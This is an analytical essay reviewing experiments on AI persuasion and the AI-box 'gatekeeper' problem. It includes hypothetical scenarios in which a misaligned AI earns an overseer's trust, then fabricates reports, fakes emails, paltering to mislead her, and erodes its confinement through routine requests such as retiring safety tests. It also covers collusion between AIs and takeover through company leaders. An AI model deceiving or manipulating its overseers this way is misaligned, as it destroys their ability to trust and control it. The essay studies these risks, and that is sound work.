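In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. Computers' speed lets them far outplay humans at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high "irreducible error", an element of chance that no amount of skill removes. They think humans are already close to that limit. If they are right about persuasion, they argue, controlling AI becomes much more manageable.

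They stress the condition about self-interest because most tests of AI persuasion leave it out. Some tests only measure whether the subject believes a claim. Others cost the subject a little money, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Later work has the same weakness. In the charity experiment that Clark describes, AI beat the canvassers by 10.8 percentage points of a £1 bonus, or about 11p. Experimenters can't ethically make subjects risk large losses, so the prediction is hard to test when the stakes are high.

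The condition also makes the prediction narrower than it sounds. Suppose a gatekeeper opens the box because the AI has convinced her that it will cure her daughter. The AI has changed her view of what her interests require, so she does not see herself as acting against them. It is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast rules out this kind of persuasion.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that Alexander had treated human ability as fixed by biology, while they think it comes mostly from tools, including AI. In their view, better AI can therefore improve human performance as well as AI performance.

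This answer defends the prediction but makes it somewhat less useful to overseers. If AI tools make human persuaders much better, AI could stay level with trained humans while both became far more persuasive than anyone is today. The gatekeeper would still face an AI that persuasive, and it would not help her that a human team with the same software could match it.

The rest of their answer is about forecasting, where they think experts with fairly simple tools can extract most of the useful information in the data. Persuasion favours the AI more, because a persuader who misjudges a listener can tell from her reply and try another approach, whereas forecasters can't change an election by predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their forecast is therefore weak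 evidence about the system Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Elections

The best data on resistance come from political campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion with little effect. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race on 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the researchers could not distinguish the second effect from zero.

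Opponents reply that a few people may be very susceptible even when the average effect is small. Coppock and colleagues looked for large differences between groups and did not find them. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Effects were also similar for attack and positive advertisements, and for viewers inside and outside closely fought states. The average also limits how many susceptible people there can be. If an advertisement pushes nobody in the opposite direction, an average shift of 0.7 percentage points means that it changes about seven votes in a thousand.

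That answers the question for a campaign but not for a gatekeeper. The researchers compared large groups, and the seven could be spread across all of them. A short advertisement is also much weaker than hours of conversation, so we can infer little from its effect about how many people would be susceptible to such a conversation.

Persuaders can gain something by testing their messages. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than half a million respondents. Some advertisements worked better than others by a small but meaningful amount, but common theories of persuasive advertising were of limited help in explaining which ones did. A boxed AI can't try six hundred messages on one gatekeeper, though it might not need to if it had already talked to millions of other people.

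*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) applies the same scepticism to AI. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. Asked whether AI persuasion would top out not far above the most persuasive humans, Mercier said yes, because few people would pay attention for long enough. Even if an AI could write a more persuasive book than any human, hardly anyone would read it.

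Mercier's argument that persuasion has narrow limits is mostly about mass audiences, but a gatekeeper's job is to read what the AI writes. He grants that the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections in person. Mercier also says that he doesn't know much about language models.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares covert with open persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot built for everyday use. For eight weeks, one version slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, when the conversation offered a natural opening. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and opinions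 moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. The researchers estimate that in a hypothetical referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of covert arguments by one.

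The gatekeeper is in the same position as the people who had the open conversation. Those people rated the AI as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted with it about autumn did (a gap of 1.55 standard deviations). They almost certainly noticed its motive but changed their minds anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of vigilance.

Mercier could answer that the participants' opinions had no consequences, so they had no reason to be on guard. There is also weak evidence that firm views give some protection. The open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people who started further from the middle of the scale, though this depended on how the researchers ran the analysis.

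Knowing that the speaker is an AI does not seem to help much either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy, labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most readers believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive under either one. The labels gave no information about what the writer wanted, so readers who were vigilant about motives had little evidence to assess.

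### People who acted against their own interests

Confidence tricks and cults are the obvious counterexamples, since both get people to do things that ruin them. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking stranger who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception work.

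Most confidence tricks depend on hiding what the speaker wants. Mercier's stranger would have got nothing if he had revealed that he was a thief. A gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI may be an adversary, which removes the easiest way to fool her. Over time, though, the AI might persuade her that it was no longer an adversary.

Cults are harder to explain, because members often keep believing despite warnings all around them. Mercier cites sociologists of religious conversion who found that people usually join a group because it meets a practical need, such as company or a way to be useful, and take on its beliefs afterwards. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* examines a community that does not welcome dissenters, and suggests that its members have moved from ordinary vigilance to a kind of recklessness. If Mercier is right about conversion,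 an AI that wanted to recruit a gatekeeper would do better to find out what was missing from her life than to argue with her. Employers could screen for some unmet needs, but a gatekeeper who was content when they hired her may be lonely a year later.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds the example of people who wrecked their lives after long conversations with chatbots, in what the press calls "AI psychosis", and gained nothing except a sense of their own importance. They knew they were talking to a machine. They are probably more mentally ill than average, as the post acknowledges, and they hadn't set out to refuse it anything. Still, their cases show that harm to the listener doesn't by itself stop an AI from influencing her.

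### Whether societies learn

Some sceptics rely more on the people around the overseer to resist the AI than on the overseer herself. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* includes an objection from a friend, who describes "an efficient market for power" in which ambitious people have already taken the easy opportunities and others react to every new move.

The post's answer is that revolutions are common. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for an opportunity.

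The experiment by Velez and colleagues offers some support for this view. The researchers told chatbots to persuade some users subtly, but those users still rated their chatbot as more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it. The effects were small, and these users did not trust the chatbot measurably less or use it less during the study. The researchers also note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in its answers.

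For a gatekeeper, this kind of learning has to happen before her conversation begins. She could study the logs of earlier attempts, and companies could let her practise against weaker systems, where losing would do little harm. The AI-box games have been little help, because most players keep their logs secret. Practice also prepares people best for arguments like those they have already met. Defenders might keep up if AI ability rose gradually, but a sudden jump would leave them trained against systems unlike the one they faced. If a mistake released a dangerous superintelligence, people might be unable to act on what they learned from it.

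### Where the ceiling lies

"There is a limit to persuasion" can mean that a ceiling exists in principle, or that it lies near what skilled humans already achieve. The first claim is almost certainly true. A two-hour conversation can contain only a finite number of different texts, so some strategy must work at least as well as any other against a given gatekeeper, and the AI can't do better than that. But this is almost no reassurance, because the best strategy might succeed 99 times in 100. A ceiling can be low enough for a child to reach, as in noughts and crosses, or far above any human player, as in chess. The limit also depends on the procedure, since even a perfect persuader would always fail against a gatekeeper who never reads the messages.

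One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a good reason to think that evolution may have brought humans much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. Persuading other people has affected reproductive success for a very long time, while our ancestors hardly needed mathematics. However, evolution only had to make people good enough to compete with other people, who had the same slow speech and patchy memory. We therefore can't infer from human ability what a persuader without those handicaps could do.

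Recent experiments are evidence against the second claim when it is applied to ordinary opinions. Researchers had earlier reported that language models were no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. AI also outperformed elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The claim could still be true of high-stakes decisions that someone has resolved not to make, because none of these experiments tested such decisions.

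## The view that earned trust is a greater danger than any single argument

In the AI-box games, and in most experiments on persuasion, the listener can tell that the other party wants something. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, argues that people should picture such an AI as their best adviser rather than the salesman they usually imagine. By the time the AI has a reason to lie, the overseer has acted on hundreds of its answers and benefited, and the false claim looks just like the true ones. Trusting the AI is in her interest. The difficulty is noticing that one claim seems wrong, and then caring enough about the truth to look into it.

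The post pessimistically assumes that AIs beat humans at every job people can do remotely, that these AIs are trying hard to instil particular false beliefs, and that nobody has taken precautions.

### The politician and the accused adviser

The post's example is a busy politician whose AI is trying to get her to believe that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI first earned her trust honestly. It had warned her about an infrastructure bill, and she ignored the warning. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. She reasonably concluded that she should listen when the AI pushes back.

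Later the AI tells her about the adviser, in its usual helpful tone, and over a month other evidence arrives.

Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work for a week and is leaving a lot of his work to his AI. This comes from someone she knows, and it may well be true. The post doesn't explain how it leads back to the AI, but if the adviser uses the same AI, it could have offered to take over his work and so caused the absence that now looks suspicious.

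A think tank report with compelling graphs shows that the adviser's suggestions on foreign policy have been consistently misguided. The AI fabricated it.

Constituents flood her inbox with demands for action on the one issue the adviser told her to ignore. Some of the emails are synthetic, and algorithms have amplified the rest. The real ones are independent of the AI, but they show only that some voters care about the issue, not whether the adviser is loyal.

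Finally, the overseer asks for the evidence on the other side, as a careful person should. But she asks the AI, which shows her the weakest counterarguments available.

To use invented numbers, suppose she first gave the accusation a one in fifty chance of being true, and each of the three reports, from the chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents, seems to her four times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 4³, or 64, and she should now think the accusation more likely true than false. If the AI would have arranged all three whatever the adviser had done, the ratio is one, and her estimate should stay at one in fifty. But she would do the second calculation only if she already suspected the AI.

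She can't settle the matter from the AI's record either. An AI that lies once in five hundred answers is 99.8 percent accurate, and anyone who relies on that figure will be wrong about the one answer that mattered to the AI's goals. The infrastructure bill showed that the AI was competent and that it was honest about infrastructure, but not that it would be honest about other subjects.

According to the post, the overseer may remember times when the AI was wrong and become very uncertain, but she would probably still side with it, because people rely on their most capable advisers when a decision is hard. The post suggests that more often she would not doubt the AI at all.

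One reply to the post gives a real case in which nobody lied. Police in the English West Midlands barred an Israeli football club's fans from a match, partly on the basis of an AI's invented account of an earlier visit by the team to Britain. The case shows that an AI's false statement can get into an official decision without anyone stopping it, and that outsiders can find the mistake afterwards, since the police chief had to apologise.

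### Why the post stops short of "1+1 = 3"

The post's prediction covers claims like the accusation against the adviser but not 1+1 = 3, because the method relies on trust for claims a person can't check. She can check a sum on her fingers, but she can't see what her adviser is thinking. People are sometimes disloyal, so the accusation is no stranger than other surprising things the AI has told her that proved true.

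That still allows a lot of harm. The claim "This model passed its safety tests" is far more ordinary than the one about the adviser, and most people who act on it have not seen the tests.

### Right wherever the user can check

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a similar mechanism. An "assistant bot" gives users correct and relevant information about daily life, where they know the truth, and generally sounds wise. Users then start to trust it over their friends on questions where they don't know the truth. Eventually they let it filter the information that reaches them, for example by reading its summaries of the news.

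Barnes points out that an AI doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if it can become their preferred source of advice and bring them back before the effect wears off. If Barnes is right, it is little reassurance that persuasive effects faded in experiments, because the participants had no further conversations with the AI.

No one has to intend the result, either. Barnes expects that companies that train assistants on customers' approval will tend to get assistants that tell customers what they want to hear, including weak versions of the views those customers oppose.

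Barnes gave a 30 percent chance that an assistant bot would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. She gave a 15 percent chance to a system that could win the trust of half the people it talked to, even after they had been warned that it might lie. She called the numbers "very made-up", but she considered the assistant twice as likely as the manipulator. She doubted the manipulator on evolutionary grounds, much like those given for epistemic vigilance, because people should be hard to sway in short interactions with someone they don't trust. An assistant that people use every day interacts with them over a long period and can earn their trust. She also thought the whole problem was perhaps a tenth as serious as the more standard ways of losing control of AI.

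Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a good record earns this kind of trust. In one experiment, students answered thirty two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and many of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The fifth conversation was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

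| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer each time | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Student got no feedback | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference. With feedback, students became much harder for the bad adviser to mislead and easier for the good one. This is a problem for keeping an AI honest with spot checks, because they expose an AI that is often wrong but also build trust in one that is waiting to lie.

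People may trust an AI before it has much of a track record. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that disagreed with participants in the first conversation persuaded them 83 percent of the time. After four accurate conversations the rate was 90 percent, which was not a significant rise. For AIs that had been right only half the time, it was 55 percent. Trust seems to begin high and fall when people catch mistakes. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a perfect record. Participants were also poor at telling why an AI had misled them. In the first experiment of the series, those whose AI had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have deceived them deliberately, though the researchers had told it to mislead them. An overseer who catches an AI in a lie may therefore mistake the lie for an error.

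These were five short conversations in one sitting, with nothing at stake, so they can't show what months of good advice would do. Other evidence suggests that familiarity could even protect people from persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on conspiracy theories, in which an AI was more persuasive to people who trusted AI more, but less persuasive to frequent users of AI. Perhaps regular users have seen AI make more mistakes. A superintelligence would make fewer, so familiarity might protect its overseer less.

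### Misleading someone with true statements

The AI in the politician's story takes a risk by fabricating a report that someone might check, and it probably didn't need to. Suppose the adviser has missed four meetings this month and backed three policies that failed. The AI could mention both facts and leave out that his mother is in hospital and that he also backed twenty policies that worked. Every sentence would be true, and the politician would still end up with a false belief. The usual name for this is paltering.

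An AI can also slant a summary without leaving facts out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave AI models three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and asked for a short summary, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution that wanted, say, more customers. Across 160 scenarios and twelve model set-ups, the institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but they moved the favourable facts towards the front and described the evidence in more flattering words. The paper illustrates the change in wording with a maximum cost of $8,900 that becomes "just $8,900". Depending on the model, the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one about 4 to 17 percentage points more often than in the neutral summary.

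An overseer who checked such a summary against a list of the facts would usually find them all there. But Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording, not its effect on readers, and a change of order may make little difference to someone who reads to the end.

Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and measured the change in belief. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by about 12 points when the model was free to lie and by 4.6 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. The second effect was smaller partly because the model sometimes would not argue for the theory at all. When it did argue under that instruction, its effect was 64 percent as large as when it was free to lie, though about 6 percent of its claims were still false.

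So honesty about each fact gives partial protection, at least against a 2024 model. A more capable AI would know many more true facts and could select from them more carefully. How much a listener can still learn from facts she knows someone has selected is both a mathematical and a psychological question.

When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and corrected its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. The politician could recover in the same way if somebody told her she had been misled. But this kind of correction depends on identifying false claims, which pure paltering doesn't contain.

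### What becomes of the gatekeeper's resolve

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue can always say no to a request for release, but an AI that relies on trust might never make one. It might instead suggest retiring a safety test that keeps raising false alarms, moving a difficult colleague to a project where he is badly needed, or summarising the logs so that the gatekeeper no longer has to read them. She handles requests like these every week, and most of them are sensible. By approving them, she could end the AI's confinement without ever agreeing to release it.

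The checks that Mercier describes also stop protecting her. They count against an unfamiliar boxed AI with an obvious motive, but an adviser with a long record of good and apparently loyal advice passes them, so even a vigilant listener would believe it. The post adds that people who stop to check everything will fall behind people who don't, if these AIs are as able as it assumes.

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a familiar everyday assistant that slipped in political arguments barely changed anyone's views. That seems to count against this view, but the assistant rarely found a chance to argue, and users had their own opinions about the policy. The politician's AI, by contrast, reports facts about matters she can't observe. No experiment has yet followed people through months of reliance on an AI and then had it tell them one important lie about something they couldn't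 observe.

### Whether a slight advantage is enough

If an overseer is swayed mainly by trust, the AI needs less skill at argument. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further and claims that an AI could take power with roughly the persuasive ability of the best humans. Twentieth-century dictators had no more than that, and their subjects built whatever weapons they ordered. Most people who seek such power fail, as the post acknowledges, but an AI could back many human proxies at once and put more effort behind those who made progress.

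The AI's most likely first targets are the heads of AI companies. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped to make. The AI would only have to convince them that it is as good as they already hope. It would then have influence over a company whose models talk to nearly a billion people and write software that runs almost everywhere. One reader suggests that the AI wouldn't need to be especially clever if it were likeable enough that several talented people became attached to it and trusted one another because they all trusted it.

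Backing many proxies works well only if a failed attempt has few consequences for the AI. A politician who realises that an AI has tried to recruit her can tell the newspapers, and its developer can switch it off, which ends the other attempts too. The study that Clark summarises found that AI already has an advantage over expert humans in text, and no AI has taken over a government as a result. A slight advantage might be enough for an AI that also had its own aims, the trust of powerful people and a way to hide its failures, but the argument depends heavily on those conditions.

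### Objections from readers

A reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asked what catastrophe an AI adviser could cause that human advisers could not. The reader argued that technical experts already exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring their politics to work, and democracies have survived them. The writer replied that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of their own thinking about whether the advice is right, whereas an AI would advise nearly all of them and summarise the documents they might have used to check its advice. The writer had no particular disaster in mind and expected harm from many decisions that are not catastrophic individually, such as ceasing to trust the adviser who would have objected to the next step.

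That is vague, but a reply to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a more specific scenario in which the AI convinces everyone that its safety problems are solved, speeds up the development of robots that can run the economy without people, and then takes over. A human expert could tell the same lie but would have no use for the robots.

The reader partly conceded the point, agreeing that if AIs were as capable as the post assumes, leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to them on every question of strategy. But the reader thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. That objection has some merit, since lasting deference doesn't require an argument. The post's writer had already granted that the AI might not need to be very persuasive.

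Rival AIs might expose the lie, but only if one of them is both inclined and able to. AIs with different goals might still collude, and a rival that never sees the politician's inbox can't tell her which emails are fake. If a rival did speak up, she would have two trusted AIs contradicting each other. The post lists several possible reactions, including losing faith in both, picking a favourite, or dismissing the conflict as an ordinary AI mistake. It presents formal debates between AIs as somewhat promising, though they depend on a human judge picking the honest side. Still, the objection has force against this story, which works only if every route to the truth passes through one AI. A politician with a second AI from another company, or a friend who telephones the adviser, would have a chance of discovering the lie.

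The same reader doubted that developers would let an AI say whatever it wanted on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The post's writer was unsure how well developers would succeed in preventing this. Tests of current models suggest that they can if they try. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 percent of conversations, while the other three did so in at least 88 percent. But a model that refuses an instruction to mislead may still want to deceive for reasons of its own. Developers also know in advance that they should control how an AI answers "Are you misaligned?", but they are unlikely to have a rule about whether one politician's adviser has been missing meetings.

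## Whether arguments made in conversation beat fixed scripts

An AI that an overseer has trusted for months may not need to argue well, but a newly boxed AI has only its arguments. It therefore matters whether a boxed AI is much more persuasive when it can compose its arguments during the conversation. If it isn't, limiting it to one written submission would prevent the overseer from asking questions and do little to protect her.

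### Conversation against a single message

The largest test is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in Britain with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, although the usual figure is 76,977 because it counts some of them more than once. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, and then talked for two to ten turns with an AI instructed to argue for the position. The control group chatted about a harmless topic such as cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the position again.

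In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word message from the same model and could not reply. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation moved it 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation moved it 3.60 points more. The paper reports these gains as 41 and 52 percent. The 52 percent is right, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1, so conversation seems to have been about 50 percent more persuasive than the message with both models.

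The researchers also contacted participants in the first experiment a month later.

| | Straight afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Read GPT-4o's 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Talked with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |

By the later measurement, conversation had lost almost all of its lead over the message, although the later estimates are imprecise and it may have kept some. Over a third of the conversation's effect remained, which the main text emphasizes, but the supplementary figures show that about half of the message's effect remained too.

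Conversation may persuade people more than a fixed message partly because the AI says more, which was also part of why AI beat elite debaters in later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. When the researchers compared persuasion strategies in the 2025 data, each extra factual claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that rough measure, GPT-4.5 would have needed twelve more claims in conversation than in its message to gain 3.6 points, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims. GPT-4.5 may have made more than the average, but the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The rest could come from answering people's doubts or from holding their attention for several minutes.

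A better experiment would include a group who each read the full transcript of someone else's conversation on the same issue. They would read as many words and claims from the same model, but its replies would address another person's doubts. If reading a transcript persuaded people as much as having a conversation, answering their particular objections would have added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include such a group.

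### Facts worked better than listening

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, which was 27 percent more and well above the result for any other instruction.

Two of the instructions that did worse than the plain one asked the AI to adapt to the listener. In deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigning, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. In moral reframing, the persuader ties the case to the listener's own values. Deep canvassing produced the longest exchanges of any strategy. In the third experiment, participants sent the deep-canvassing AI about 6.7 messages each, compared with 5.4 for the AI that focused on facts, but changed their minds less.

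So more exchange doesn't by itself persuade people. This may be partly because the persuader was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that deep canvassing could suffer if people find an AI less empathic than a human, and their results don't show that the method fails when people use it. The ten-turn limit also worked against deep canvassing, since a model that spends its first few turns asking questions has fewer left for arguing.

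The models' claims could persuade people without being true. The most persuasive models were less accurate when told to concentrate on information, and the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. But when the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making so many claims.

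Only one kind of training gave a further gain. The researchers first trained openly available models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no significant difference. They then used the system in which a second model picks each reply from a set of drafts, which added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

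Choosing each reply based on the conversation so far helped, whereas copying what had worked on other people had no effect. This looks like evidence that adapting arguments to the listener makes them more persuasive, although the second model may have picked replies that would have worked on anyone. Repeating the experiment with a second model that was not given the listener's messages would show how much of the gain depended on the listener.

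Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the best model, instruction and training. In their estimate, the average effect rose from 9.4 points to 15.9, and the effect among people who had disagreed at the start rose from 15.2 to 26.1. A gatekeeper also starts by disagreeing, so the larger figures are the relevant ones. But someone who began at 20 and moved 26 points would end at 46, still slightly on the side of refusal.

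### The study that found almost no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran a similar comparison in the United States and got a different answer. About 1,860 people took part in an experiment on immigration and about 1,820 in one on politics in school lessons. A third were in control groups, which got a message or a chat about board games. GPT-4 tried to move the others away from their existing view, if they had one. Some read a general message, and some read a message that GPT-4 had fitted to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly. The last group had a "motivational interview", a technique from counselling. GPT-4 offered them no new arguments and asked questions to bring out any doubts they already had.

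All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except that the interview had no clear effect on views about immigration. Direct conversation did no better than the general message. The researchers had expected the interview to work best, but it was often the weakest.

This study differs less from Hackenburg and colleagues' than it appears to, although they write that their result "contrasts sharply" with smaller studies such as this one. In the British experiments, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a message. If the same had been true in America, where a message moved people by about three points, conversation would have added about 1.5 points, which is roughly the smallest difference Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. The American data show no sign of such a gain, but they can't rule it out.

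The instructions to the AI differed too. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. They wanted to know whether interaction itself persuades people, so they had another model summarise each case in a sentence to check that the arguments were much the same in every group, whether people talked to GPT-4 or read a message. The British conversations had room for many more arguments. If conversation persuades mainly by making room for more facts, we should expect both results.

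Other differences could have contributed. Immigration and schools are two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, while people probably had weaker opinions on many of the British issues. GPT-4 was also an older model. These differences help explain why everything worked less well, but not why conversation in particular would have lost its advantage.

The deep-canvassing and interview results are consistent. In both countries, an AI that focused on the listener's own thoughts was less persuasive than one that supplied arguments. If replying to objections does help, that is probably because the replies are informative.

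A third experiment, reported in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), tracked when people changed their minds. GPT-5 argued with them about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and they rated the claim again after every message. About half of the 84 people in this analysis barely moved. The others moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. If the AI persuaded people mainly by learning their objections and answering them, their opinions should have kept moving as it learned more. The sample is small, most of the conversations were short, and rating the claim after each message may have changed how people responded. Even so, the results show little sign that the AI grew more persuasive as it got to know someone.

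### What personal facts add

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Their sample was large enough to put the true figure between 0.22 and 0.64. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from a message that GPT-4 wrote using the reader's age, religion, income, occupation, home city and politics.

Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect. They had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the groups the opponent was given background facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side by 81.7 percent, compared with a debate between two humans. Without them, the increase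 was 21.3 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the same facts.

Suppose 30 of every 100 people would come to agree with a human opponent. At these odds, about 34 would come to agree with GPT-4 without the personal facts, and about 44, or ten more, with them.

But the study had only about 150 debates in each group, and the increase of 81.7 percent could have been anything from 26 to 161 percent. Both headline figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so the effect of personalisation is the difference between them, which is even less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several methods of personalisation in thousands of conversations, and none added more than a point. Their estimate of the average effect of this kind of information deserves far more weight.

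In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) argue that asking which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether personalisation works. A persuader can always ignore what they know about the listener, so in principle the knowledge can only help.

Demographic facts are a poor guide to what will persuade one particular person. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there are two arguments for releasing an AI. Half of all gatekeepers would move 14 points on hearing the argument about curing diseases and 6 on hearing the one about rival companies, and the other half would do the reverse. An AI that picked at random would move people by 10 points on average. If it knew each gatekeeper well enough to pick correctly every time, it would move them by 14. If it knew only their age and politics, and could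 pick correctly 60 percent of the time, it would move them by 10.8. Knowing these facts would therefore add only 0.8 points, although knowing each person well would add 4.

Hackenburg and colleagues instead think their small effect supports theories on which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. If everyone responds to the same arguments, even perfect knowledge of the gatekeeper would give the AI almost no advantage. But their data can't fully rule out that people differ a lot in ways a questionnaire doesn't capture.

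A participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it should reveal much more than their age about which argument will work, but giving the AI this information also added less than a point, which favours their reading. But the AI without this information could learn some of it by talking to the person, so the experiment measured only the benefit of having it in advance. In the first experiment, people also sent slightly fewer messages to the personalised AI under all eight instructions, perhaps because it raised their reasons straight away and left them less to say.

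The persuaders in these experiments had at most a questionnaire and a few sentences about each participant. An overseer's AI could have far better information, such as years of her messages and a record of every request she had refused at first and later approved. Argyle and colleagues accept that some "difficult-to-obtain background information" might make customised messages more persuasive. The AI-box players who knew their opponents well also had much more information. One of them won, but another misjudged which attacks would work.

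### Answering someone's own reasons

The best-known case of an AI fitting evidence to what a person has said is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds trying to refute that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. In their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) stress that participants had called these beliefs important to them.

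These people were closer to a gatekeeper than most respondents to political surveys are, because they held a view, could say why, and cared about it. A fixed script would work poorly on them. Someone who doubts the moon landing because of the shadows in the photographs needs a different answer from someone who doubts it because of radiation. Scripts do even worse with new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to conspiracy theories about events still in progress, for which nobody could have written all the answers in advance.

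In later experiments, Costello and colleagues showed that the same approach can also increase belief. They asked people for a theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for or against it. Belief started at about 55 on the 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The difference in size between these changes was not significant.

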